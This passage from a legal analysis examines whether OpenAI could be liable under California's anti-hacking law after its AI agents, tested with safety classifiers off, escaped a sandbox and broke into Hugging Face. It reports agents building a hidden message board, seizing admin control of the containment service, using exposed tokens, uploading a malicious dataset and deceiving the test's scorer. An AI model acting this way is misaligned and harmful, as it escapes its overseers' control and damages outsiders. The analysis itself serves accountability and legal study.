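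But GPT-5.6 Sol powered only about 5% of the agents in the attack. By OpenAI's account, one of these agents ran code on a Hugging Face production server and obtained temporary credentials, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further. Another copied a small number of rows from a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten rows of a protected dataset. These intrusions are serious and would matter in a case about unauthorized access, but OpenAI attributes the main chain of events to the internal research model.

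OpenAI probably never added the missing classifiers to the internal research model. The model was not a product, so there was no customer version from which OpenAI could have removed them. OpenAI writes of "certain safeguards disabled" without distinguishing between the two models. Staff may have used the research model with some classifiers in other work, in which case "disabled" would be accurate, but OpenAI has not published enough about its internal use to confirm this.

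The refusals are harder to classify, and they matter more because they were part of the model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI doesn't say what they were "reduced" relative to. It might have taken a model that readily refused to hack and trained it to refuse less, or it might equally have tested a research model that never had a commercial model's full safety training. The second possibility has some support, because OpenAI lists "model training" among the production safeguards that its research often lacks. If OpenAI deliberately trained the model to refuse less, it weakened the main attacker's guardrails in the ordinary sense of the word, but if it skipped some of the safety training, "left unprotected" would be more accurate. The training details that OpenAI cut from METR's public report may contain the answer.

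LASST's claim of a "decision" fits better if OpenAI removed a classifier than if it never included one, since somebody has to act to remove it. But Hugging Face faced the same agents either way, and leaving a default unreviewed may be worse than accepting a risk after weighing it.

No published source says that OpenAI deliberately loosened the containment for this test. Its last known changes before the breach tightened it. On July 5 and 6, after agents had taken control of Artifactory, OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving new research runs a shared login credential, closed the routes that agents had exploited and limited the requests they could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run in METR's collection began, an agent reached a public website.

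This sequence looks like a repair that didn't go far enough. Whether OpenAI should have resumed testing so soon depends on what its staff understood about the earlier incidents. The sequence doesn't suggest that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to be able to reach the internet, and an open route would have spoiled the test by letting them look up answers.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in saying that sophisticated agents defeated its containment. Some support from elsewhere exists for the claim that Artifactory had real flaws. OpenAI reported them to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, and says the two companies worked together to reproduce them and check the fixes. JFrog would have had little reason to accept blame for holes that OpenAI had simply left open. LASST doesn't appear to dispute the flaws either. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint,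 the agents were supposed to be sealed off from the internet except for Artifactory.

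## What OpenAI would have to have intended

OpenAI's staff set up the July test deliberately, but that doesn't establish whether they intended to switch off the filters, to expose outsiders to a risk, or to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI admits that it left the filters off on purpose. Whether it knowingly put outsiders at risk is disputed. No published evidence shows that anyone at the company wanted the agents to break into Hugging Face.

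LASST's hacking claim can't rest on the filters alone. CDAFA, California's anti-hacking law, doesn't require anyone to keep a safeguard switched on.

### The filters, the risk and the break-in

Two days after the disclosure, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya wrote in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that "[n]obody told the model to attack Hugging Face." METR later supported this when it found that the instructions confined each agent to one specified flaw in its assigned target. One way to tell whether people intend a result is to ask whether their plan would have failed without it. OpenAI's plan would have gone better without the break-in, because a developer learns little about an agent's hacking skill if the agent steals the answers. At most, then, the break-in was a side effect that someone at OpenAI foresaw.

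The risk to outsiders is harder to assess. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing advanced AI models" without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It says OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". That wording alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, but not that it knew the environment was flawed. A company that tests a dangerous model in a sandbox it believes is secure has not knowingly endangered anyone, although it may have been careless about the sandbox.

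The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. To ignore a sign, OpenAI must have noticed it, whereas it could have missed one through carelessness. The state does not have to choose between the two yet, but LASST needs something close to "ignored", and probably more than that.

According to the summary in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI replied to the state that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab faces. That might be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is a poor argument that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

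There is plenty of evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger in general. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that the ExploitGym paper, published on May 11 by sixteen authors, some from OpenAI, already documented agents seeking out ways to attack. In a second lawsuit, filed in November with LASST's founder Tyler Whitmer among the lawyers, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) makes the broader claim that five AI developers "know these systems do not consistently act in accordance with their intentions". OpenAI would find that hard to deny. But a car maker that knows some of its cars will crash does not knowingly cause each crash, so LASST has to connect OpenAI's general knowledge to this test and to this kind of access.

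### Five states of mind

Lawyers grade a person's state of mind by how closely it connects to the harm. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft code from 1962 that California never adopted, distinguishes purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Courts also treat willful blindness as a substitute for knowledge.

Suppose a researcher is measuring how a toxic gas spreads through a laboratory. She props open an inner safety door because it would close automatically and ruin the measurement, and she relies on an outer seal to protect the building next door. The seal leaks, and the gas makes a neighbor ill.

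| State of mind | Meaning | The researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She acts in order to bring the result about | She wants the gas to reach the neighbor |
| Knowledge | She is aware of the fact, or practically certain of the result, whether or not she wants it | She knows that the seal is broken and that gas will get through |
| Willful blindness | She believes the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it | She thinks the seal has probably failed, and cancels an inspection so that nobody can tell her |
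| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead | She knows that the seal leaked last month, doubts the repair, and starts the test anyway |
| Negligence | She fails to take the care a reasonable person would take | She never thinks about the seal, though a careful researcher would have checked it |

She props the inner door open intentionally in every row, so calling that act intentional doesn't distinguish the rows. The same is true of OpenAI's classifiers, which correspond to the inner door. The outer seal corresponds to the containment, and the legal question is what OpenAI's staff believed about the containment when they restarted the tests on July 7.

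CDAFA requires knowledge, so recklessness or negligence would not be enough for LASST's hacking claim. Someone at OpenAI had knowledge if they were practically certain that agents would get out again and enter other people's computers. Someone who only doubted that the rebuilt Artifactory would contain them was reckless at worst. If nobody gave the risk much thought, OpenAI may have been negligent. Which description fits depends on how staff understood the incidents of May and June.

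### The three hacking offenses

LASST alleges three CDAFA offenses, and differences in their wording affect what it must prove. The access offense, in section 502(c)(7) of the Penal Code, applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed any computer". The statute defines access to include giving a computer instructions or getting output from it. Running code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers meets that definition. Because the offense also covers causing a computer to be accessed, OpenAI could be liable even if it didn't access the servers itself.

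The data offense, in section 502(c)(2), applies to anyone who "knowingly accesses and without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". The agents clearly took data, since they downloaded private code and other private data. But the provision has no equivalent of "causes to be accessed", so on its face it requires LASST to show that OpenAI itself accessed the servers. Section 502(j) might help LASST, because it treats a person who causes access across jurisdictional lines "by any means" as having "personally accessed" the computer. That subdivision mainly concerns where someone can bring a case, though, and a court may not apply it beyond that question.

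The last offense is knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant". The term covers viruses and worms, and more generally instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without the owner's permission. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, LASST alleges that agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, including production credentials. This fits the definition fairly well. But here too the statute has no wording about causing someone else to introduce the contaminant. The agents made the dataset, and it is hard to imagine that an employee knew about that particular file while it was in use.

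The access offense is therefore LASST's best option. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) requires only one violation, so LASST could lose on the data and contaminant offenses and still win.

### What "knowingly" requires

Under Section 7 of the Penal Code, "knowingly" means only "a knowledge that the facts exist which bring the act or omission within" the code, and a person need not know that the act is illegal. OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that its staff had never heard of CDAFA, or that they thought the law covered only human hackers. But if nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were entering Hugging Face's servers, they lacked knowledge that the offense requires.

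Federal courts have done much of the detailed interpretation of CDAFA, applying it alongside the federal hacking law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for California held that a company that collected data from Facebook with users' consent did not violate CDAFA at first. After Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, the company knew it no longer had permission, and everything it took from then on was a violation. OpenAI received no such letter before or during the break-in, but perhaps it didn't need one, since no reasonable person thinks a company allows strangers to run code on its production servers.

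It is less clear whether the defendant must know that permission is missing. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the same court read the data offense to require only "knowing access", followed by taking or using the data without permission. This could matter here because Hugging Face lets the public read most of its site. An employee who had seen agents browsing public pages on July 8 would have known only about access that Hugging Face ordinarily allows. LASST might argue that OpenAI was responsible for anything the agents did afterwards without permission, whether or not the employee knew about it. That is a strained reading of the access offense, whose text places "knowingly" next to "without permission". The argument also assumes that some employee was watching, which OpenAI denies.

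LASST would still have an easier case under CDAFA than under some other laws. The main federal offense requires a person to access a computer "intentionally" and without authorization. Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure unauthorized access, and Mishcon de Reya thinks that intent was absent here. The firm suggests that reckless or negligent release of such a system may fall into a gap in British law. It thinks the same conduct by a human would probably have violated the US federal statute, but finds the law uncertain when no individual directed the intrusion.

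### LASST's argument in steps

The published quotations and summaries of the complaint support the following reconstruction:

1. AI agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, took data and introduced malicious files.
2. OpenAI developed and ran those agents, so it either accessed the computers through them or caused the access.
3. The access was knowing. The agents knew what they were doing, or else OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".
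4. Under AB 316, OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted autonomously.
5. OpenAI therefore violated CDAFA.
6. A business that violates CDAFA commits an unlawful business practice, and LASST lost staff time as a result, so a court can order OpenAI to stop.

OpenAI would have difficulty disputing the break-in itself, because it published most of the facts. It could argue that the malicious dataset isn't a contaminant, but that wouldn't affect the access offense. The last step is also mostly sound, apart from the doubts about LASST's standing. OpenAI might object that an internal experiment isn't a business practice. This would probably fail, because the UCL covers a single "business act", and OpenAI presents such evaluations as part of bringing models to market.

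The trouble lies in between, in attributing to OpenAI both what the agents did and what anyone knew about it.

### Whether the agents' conduct is OpenAI's

"OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," LASST writes in a line that both Constantin and Lotz quote. In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else, such as an employee or a broker, and the principal is often responsible for what that person does. An AI agent does not have this legal status, because under California's Civil Code "any person may be an agent", and software is not a person.

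The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a widely cited 2006 summary of American law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, LASST doesn't need the law of employers and employees. Someone who breaks a window with a drone has broken the window, and OpenAI likewise accessed Hugging Face, using software that it built and ran on its own computers.

OpenAI's best answer is that the agents disregarded their instructions, which tools don't usually do. It could also cite a 2002 California case about lottery promoters who used Visa's logo. The appeals court held that the UCL doesn't make a defendant liable for somebody else's acts, and that the defendant must have participated in the practice or controlled it. OpenAI would say that it didn't take part in the intrusion or control the agents during it.

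But Visa was dealing with independent businesses, whereas OpenAI built these agents, gave them their tasks and could have shut them down at any time. To rely on that case, OpenAI would have to treat its own software as an outsider. A court will probably accept that OpenAI caused the access, at least in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without OpenAI's test. It is harder to say whether the missing safeguards caused it.

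### Whether the agents' knowledge counts

LASST's boldest claim is that the knowledge was the agents' own. According to Lotz, it alleges that they "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission. The argument is attractive because the agents' written reasoning contains the kind of evidence that prosecutors look for in a hacker's messages. Agents described their own conduct in terms that METR summarized as "out of scope and unethical", and they went ahead.

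The main legal difficulty is that CDAFA applies to a "person" who acts knowingly. Companies count as persons, and the law attributes to them the knowledge of the people who work for them. If the agents are only instruments, their acts are OpenAI's acts, but they have no minds whose knowledge the law could attribute to the company. Similarly, if a navigation system contained the information that a road was private, a court would still ask what the driver knew.

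LASST could reply that a navigation system doesn't weigh whether to trespass, whereas the agents represented the relevant facts, drew conclusions from them and chose what to do next. On that view, a court could find that the agents functioned as if they knew without deciding whether they were conscious. Otherwise, a company could hand every decision to software and then truthfully say that no person knew anything. Whitmer told Lotz that the suit is meant to secure "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or to a company.

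In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a reader named Archer rejects talk of models having intentions: "The only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action." People who hold this view generally want to keep attention on the company, but it would help OpenAI in court. If all the intent is in the prompt, and the agents were prompted to attack only their assigned target, then nobody intended to enter Hugging Face. Platformer holds that a lab can be responsible for its models even though it doesn't fully control them. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the lab knew.

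The closest well-known precedent is *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case in which a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange argued that the trades were void because the seller knew of the mistake. The Court of Appeal asked what the programmer had known or believed when he wrote the software, partly because the program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input. OpenAI's agents aren't predictable in that way, so the court's reasoning doesn't fully apply to them, and the decision doesn't bind California courts. But it suggests that judges will look first at a human's state of mind.

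If a California court did treat the agents like employees, the Civil Code would deem OpenAI to know whatever they knew and ought to have passed on. This rule can apply even if an agent keeps quiet, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it just because the agents, according to LASST, "did not attempt to notify humans". But the rule has an exception for agents who are working against their principal, and OpenAI could point to the agents' efforts to deceive the test's scoring system. The phrase "out of scope" is good evidence that the agents knew they lacked permission, but it is also awkward for LASST because the permission they thought they lacked was partly OpenAI's.

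LASST could win on the agents' knowledge alone only if the court extended the law. A trial judge would have little reason to do that if the evidence about OpenAI's employees were enough to decide the case.

### What an employee would have to have known

The other route requires LASST to show that a person at OpenAI knew. Although CDAFA is part of the Penal Code, this is a civil case, so the standard of proof is "more likely than not" rather than "beyond a reasonable doubt," and LASST can rely on circumstantial evidence.

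The evidence would have to show that OpenAI knew about its agents' access to Hugging Face's systems while it was happening, not just afterwards. The published versions of OpenAI's account differ on whether its own responders connected the intrusion to its agents or Hugging Face told it, but both say OpenAI found out after the intrusion had ended.

The other November lawsuit makes this harder for LASST. Its opening paragraph describes the Hugging Face attack as an incident "which OpenAI did not discover until days after it happened". That document carries the names of Whitmer and Jason Harrow, whose firm, Gerstein Harrow, also represents LASST. The sentence doesn't bind LASST, because their clients in that case are other nonprofits, but OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote it.

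"Actual knowledge" must therefore mean something else to work. LASST could argue that when employees restarted the tests, they knew agents were practically certain to enter outside computers again. The statute refers to "any computer", so it might not matter that nobody could have predicted the agents would enter Hugging Face's in particular. Similarly, the researcher in the laboratory example knows she will make a neighbor ill even if she can't tell which one.

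This version is coherent, but practical certainty is a high standard. The attorney general's complaint says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. With that many cases, a vague worry could become near certainty, but only if staff knew of enough of them before July 7 and expected them to continue. OpenAI would answer that it had just rebuilt Artifactory to close the known routes. Engineers usually trust their own repairs, though they may be wrong to.

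LASST may also find that no single employee knew enough. One team might have known that the classifiers were off, another that agents had previously reached the internet, and a manager might have approved the restart without knowing either fact in detail. In a 1987 case about unreported cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed jurors to combine what different Bank of New England employees knew. Other courts have been wary of this approach because it can make a company guilty even if all its employees were innocent, and California courts don't have to follow the 1987 decision.

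### Willful blindness

LASST could argue willful blindness even without a person who knew. The US Supreme Court stated the usual test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer bought an SEB fryer and copied it. The fryer had no US patent markings because SEB had made it for sale abroad. The manufacturer then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents but didn't mention the copying, and the lawyer found none. The court held that a jury could treat the manufacturer as having known about SEB's patent.

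Under the test for willful blindness, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk", but the Supreme Court rejected that as too weak. It described someone who only knows about a serious risk as reckless, and someone who should have known about it as negligent. Much of the public criticism of OpenAI, including the state's charge that it "ignored or missed signs", describes indifference to a risk, which isn't willful blindness.

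In LASST's case, the fact would probably be that agents were still getting out after the restart and entering computers they had no right to enter. LASST would have to show that an employee thought this likely and then took some step to avoid finding out. The obvious candidate for that step is the missing monitoring, since software that reads agents' reasoning could have revealed the escape. But OpenAI says it had concentrated that software on the coding agents its staff use, which sounds more like a misplaced priority than an attempt to avoid bad news. Its security monitoring of the research network was also on, and a company trying to stay ignorant would have had reason to turn that off too.

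The evidence of intent would be stronger if discovery produced a message in which someone advised against checking the agents' traffic because of what it might show. It would also be stronger if staff had withheld the June incident from a safety review, much as the manufacturer withheld the copying from its lawyer. No evidence of this kind is public.

It is also unclear whether California courts would accept willful blindness as a form of knowledge under CDAFA. *Global-Tech* interpreted a federal patent law, so it doesn't bind a state court reading a state statute. LASST can argue that willful blindness is an old and widely accepted idea in criminal law, and that without it people could escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Model Penal Code is more favorable to LASST in one way, because it treats awareness of a high probability that a fact exists as knowledge, even if the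 person did nothing to avoid confirming it. But it makes an exception for a person who actually believes that the fact does not exist, and OpenAI would say that its staff believed the repair had worked.

OpenAI's best argument is that California's legislature can broaden the word "knowingly" when it wants to. The state's False Claims Act, which covers fraud against public bodies, defines the word to include deliberate ignorance and even reckless disregard, while the Penal Code's general definition contains no such language. No published California decision appears to settle the point for CDAFA. A judge may well accept willful blindness in principle, because rejecting it would reward people for avoiding the facts, but would then probably require real proof of both parts of the test.

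### What AB 316 changes

Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the AI and is "thus responsible". According to Constantin, LASST also says that lawmakers acted after warnings that AI could escape human control.

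The first half of LASST's sentence is plainly right. The conclusion goes further than the statute, which stops developers from using an agent's independence by itself as a defense but does not make them automatically responsible. The statute expressly lets defendants raise other defenses, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI could still try to show that the missing classifiers made no difference or that nobody could have predicted the attack.

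AB 316 doesn't relieve LASST of having to prove knowledge under CDAFA either. The law restricts the defenses OpenAI can raise, but if LASST offers no evidence of knowledge, OpenAI can win without raising any. The section's place in the Civil Code supports this reading. It belongs to a group of provisions that begins with California's general rule on negligence, and a plaintiff suing for negligence doesn't have to prove knowledge.

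LASST's best reply relies on the words "may not assert". It could argue that OpenAI's witnesses are in effect asserting the agents' autonomy when they testify that they didn't know what the agents were doing. That reading would turn a ban on one excuse into something close to strict liability, which is liability without fault. It is also hard to reconcile with the part of the law that preserves evidence on foreseeability, since a company can hardly explain what it expected the AI to do without describing how the AI's behavior differed. A judge would more likely let OpenAI's witnesses describe what they knew, but stop its lawyers from arguing that the agents, rather than the company, were to blame.

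The law may not apply to LASST's case, because it covers AI that "is alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, which isn't suing. The harm LASST claims is the staff time it spent responding. It can argue that this counts as a harm and that the agents caused it, because nobody would have needed briefings without the break-in. If California's courts accept diverted staff time as an injury for standing, it would be odd to say it isn't a harm here. OpenAI would respond that an AI hasn't harmed a nonprofit that chooses to hold briefings, and that lawmakers meant people an AI injures directly.

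The text of AB 316 supports either reading, and no published decision appears to interpret it yet. The answer matters less than LASST's emphasis on the law suggests. If AB 316 doesn't apply, OpenAI could argue that its agents acted on their own, but that would not be a complete defense because CDAFA already covers anyone who knowingly "causes" access. If AB 316 does apply, LASST still has to show that someone at OpenAI knew or chose not to know, unless a court is willing to count the agents' own knowledge.

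## What OpenAI knew before the breach

Before cyber tests resumed on July 7, OpenAI's staff saw signs at least three times (around May 26, on June 27 and on July 5) that agents were getting out of bounds. If anyone at the company knew that its agents would enter other people's computers, or deliberately avoided finding out, the proof is probably in how staff handled these warnings. Nearly everything public about the warnings comes from the technical report, in which OpenAI describes decisions without naming who made them or quoting what they wrote.

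| Date | What the agents did | What staff knew at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8 to 13 | Tried to misuse Artifactory, then began leaving each other notes there | Nothing, as far as OpenAI has reported | None reported |
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet through Artifactory | A team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | None reported |
| June 26 | Took administrator control of Artifactory | Nothing reported until July 5 | None until July 5 |
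| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4 and 5 | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Responders found evidence of the administrator-level takeover | Staff took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
| July 7 | Began new cyber test runs | Leaders of incident response did not know about the message board, by OpenAI's account | None beyond the repair |

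### What OpenAI reconstructed afterwards

OpenAI has traced the first file that agents left in Artifactory to April 20, before any of the warnings. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a workaround, tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and accidentally left a file there.

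On May 12, an agent that needed a missing protein database file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. On May 13, other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the message board grew from these notes. The same day, an agent with permission to read web pages looked for the same protein file on Hugging Face, using a login token that one of the site's users had exposed.

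OpenAI doesn't mention anyone noticing this in May, though in hindsight it looks like an early version of what happened in July. Someone has to suspect a problem before they can be willfully blind to it. The notes were probably easy to miss, because OpenAI had given all the agents the same Artifactory login, so they could post notes without exploiting a flaw.

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that they had probed off-limits infrastructure more and more often over one training run that contributed to the internal research model. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. This evidence was in OpenAI's records before July, but the company didn't know about it because nobody had read them, which may have been careless.

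LASST's complaint relies partly on dates that show only when the agents acted. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint says the agents took control of Artifactory on June 26. OpenAI reports that its staff found evidence of the takeover on July 5, so the June date doesn't help LASST prove what OpenAI knew.

### The team that noticed in late May

Agents got onto the internet through Artifactory on May 26. OpenAI writes that around the same time, an internal team observed an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". "Disallowed" means forbidden, not necessarily blocked. OpenAI hasn't said which team it was or whether the team told anyone else.

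The Next Web's article *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI "knew in late May that models in testing were exploiting a flaw". That goes further than OpenAI's own wording. The team saw that agents were online but may not have known how they got there.

Agents in an unrelated research project were also misusing the service that lets some research runs read web pages that day. With login tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed, they created a repository on the site and set up a relay there to reach other websites. The team could have seen this activity, the Artifactory traffic or both.

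LASST should want to know whether the team saw agents loading public web pages or using other people's Hugging Face accounts. In the first case, the team knew that agents could get past their containment, but reading a public page isn't hacking. In the second, someone at OpenAI knew six weeks before the breach that agents were acting without permission on the site they later broke into. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity is connected to the July intrusion, but that activity could still show what staff had reason to expect.

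Willful blindness requires believing that a fact is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Depending on what the team saw, the late-May evidence might meet the first condition. It doesn't meet the second, because nothing public suggests that the team deliberately avoided learning more. If the team simply failed to pass on what it saw, that was a lapse rather than willful blindness.

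### The alert on June 27

The June 27 alert is stronger evidence for LASST. A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required".

Ten days before the restart, people at OpenAI knew that agents in the same test were coordinating through a channel nobody had given them and using Artifactory to get further into the network. Axios wrote that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. "Missed" is inaccurate for June 27, because people at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing and the company failed to act.

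In its technical report, OpenAI conceded only that, with the benefit of hindsight, early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response. In the accompanying blog post it wrote "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. Hindsight is a good excuse for missing a pattern in a few stray notes in May, but a weaker one for June 27, when responders had already identified the message board.

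OpenAI doesn't explain the advice to let the run continue. Perhaps the responders weren't alarmed because the agents had been told to hack, and scanning a network is a normal part of hacking. They may also have received many similar alerts that came to nothing, which would have made this one stand out much less than it does now. The word "advised" suggests that someone else, possibly whoever was running the test, made the final decision.

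The responders apparently didn't discover that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the previous evening. OpenAI writes that the July 5 responders found evidence of the takeover "this time", which implies that the earlier responders had not. The agents kept control for more than a week.

On the published facts, letting the run continue on June 27 doesn't amount to willful blindness either. Nothing shows that the responders thought agents were leaving OpenAI's network and entering other people's computers. They tolerated misconduct they already knew about, which is closer to the "deliberate indifference" that the Supreme Court found insufficient in *Global-Tech*. It would be different if the on-call staff had avoided examining Artifactory because they expected to find something that would force them to stop the test.

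### The July repair and the restart

OpenAI found the takeover because the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it failed late on July 4. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized user account and programs that let agents run commands on the service. They took Artifactory offline, saved a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running less than six hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI reported the flaw behind the takeover to JFrog, Artifactory's maker, on July 6 and resumed the cyber tests the next day.

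By July 5, staff knew that agents had taken over one of OpenAI's own services. The service was also the agents' link to outside software, so staff had an obvious reason to check whether the agents had used it to get out. The agents had been doing so since May 26. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone checked before the restart. The saved storage probably contained the agents' messages, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone read them in time.

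The unread files give LASST its best chance of proving willful blindness. Staff who were too busy to read them would have been hasty, not willfully blind. But if someone suspected what the files contained and told colleagues not to look, that would come close to meeting the test. Saving the files counts against willful blindness, though, since people who want to stay ignorant don't usually keep the evidence.

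OpenAI says the message board and the significance of the agents' communications were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This is hard to reconcile with the events of June 27 unless the on-call staff didn't pass the information on, which may well be what happened. OpenAI now plans to define which kinds of agent behavior staff must escalate, and to whom. It also says such behavior doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, so perhaps nobody was sure whose job it was to respond. OpenAI's explanation covers only the leaders of incident response, and someone else may have approved the restart.

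There is good evidence that staff believed the repair had worked. It closed the routes they knew about, and the agents that escaped on July 8 had to exploit a separate, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI doesn't say whether the three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, the day before the cyber tests resumed, came from staff testing the repair or from agents still trying to get out.

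But the repair changed only Artifactory and the way agents used it. The internal research model had access to the message board and the internet during training, and on July 8 its agents invented a new way to leave messages. Anyone who knew about the old board had reason to wonder whether the model had learned to look for such channels. Since June 17, agents had also been exchanging messages on a second copy of Artifactory. OpenAI hasn't said whether the repair covered that copy.

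### Whether separate employees' knowledge adds up

By OpenAI's account, no single person knew all the relevant facts. One team had seen agents online in May, the June responders knew about the message board, and the July responders knew about the takeover. The people running the test presumably knew that the classifiers were off. To prove that "OpenAI" knew something, LASST has to connect these people's knowledge to the company.

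The simplest way to show what OpenAI knew is to rely on one well-informed employee, because the Civil Code treats a company as having notice of what its staff should have told it. The June responders surely should have reported a message board built by agents under test, so OpenAI can't dismiss their knowledge just because its leaders hadn't heard about it. But this rule attributes to the company only what those responders knew, and no public evidence shows that they expected a break-in at another company. "Notice" can also mean less than the actual knowledge that CDAFA, the anti-hacking law, seems to require.

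LASST could instead ask the court to add the fragments of knowledge together, as the federal appeals court did in the Bank of New England case. A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by cashing several smaller checks at once, and the bank had not filed the reports the law required. The court reasoned that a company shouldn't escape liability just because it divides its work into small parts.

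Not every court accepts LASST's kind of argument. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a fraud case about a government contractor's conflicts of interest, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to accept it as proof of a company's guilty knowledge. The bank case is also easier to justify because the bank had a legal duty to gather and report the information, while CDAFA forbids knowing access but doesn't require companies to pool their warnings.

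Even combined, the facts might not be enough for LASST. They would show that agents running without filters had reached the internet, organized themselves and taken over the service meant to contain them, but also that the engineers believed they had repaired that service. This is better evidence that another escape was a serious risk than that it was practically certain.

Willful blindness is even harder to prove by combining what several people thought and did. If one employee suspected that agents were still getting out, and another failed to check the logs for unrelated reasons, neither was avoiding the truth. LASST would have a better argument if managers had arranged not to hear bad news, but no published evidence suggests they did.

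### When OpenAI learned about the unsolvable tasks

LASST also objects that OpenAI gave agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or about 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so they probably did push agents toward the board.

OpenAI says this count came from its investigation, which followed up on claims by ExploitGym's creators that some tasks might be impossible. It gives no date for the count or the claims. Some of those creators worked at OpenAI, so it is quite possible that someone there knew before July that the test contained defective tasks.

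It would have been harder for OpenAI to know which tasks were defective. The ExploitGym paper reports that GPT-5.5 left 778 tasks unsolved. These would have included both impossible tasks and very difficult ones, and OpenAI could narrow the list only by running stronger models or examining the tasks individually.

Even with a complete list of the broken tasks, OpenAI would have known only that the agents would fail some tasks. To foresee the break-in, staff also had to realize that persistent agents look for a way out when a task is impossible. The spreadsheet agent did this on May 8, but nothing indicates that anyone studied the episode before the breach. Knowledge of the broken tasks would therefore be better evidence that OpenAI ran the test carelessly than that it knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems.

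### Two readings of the restart

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight or safety procedures" (quoted in Farrell 2026, *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent*). In the state's complaint, he alleges that OpenAI continued testing "even in the face of evidence that its cybersecurity safeguards were insufficient". On this harsher reading, OpenAI knew the test was unsafe when it restarted it on July 7 with the filters still off. The June 27 findings support this reading. So does the limited scope of the repair, since OpenAI lists no pre-restart changes to the classifiers, the models' refusals or the monitoring of their reasoning.

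The more favorable reading is that OpenAI found a fault, fixed it and believed the fix would hold. This fits the published evidence better, at least for whoever approved the restart, because engineers who expected the agents to get out again would have had little reason to spend two days closing the routes they knew about. But they may have believed in the fix because nobody had asked what else went wrong. If so, OpenAI was probably negligent, and some of its staff may have been reckless, but neither is enough under CDAFA.

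The records of the decision to resume would do the most to settle the question. If the person who approved it had read the June 27 findings, or if a colleague had warned that the agents would escape again, the harsher reading would become much more plausible. If that person had seen only a report of an outage and a completed repair, OpenAI's account would be well supported. The on-call staff's reasons for letting the June run continue would matter almost as much, as would what the late-May team saw and told others.

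The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. If those policies required a pause or senior approval after a containment failure, the quick restart would look much worse. The state also says OpenAI has admitted more than 80 losses of control. A dated list of them would show how many came before July 7, and whether earlier repairs had failed too.

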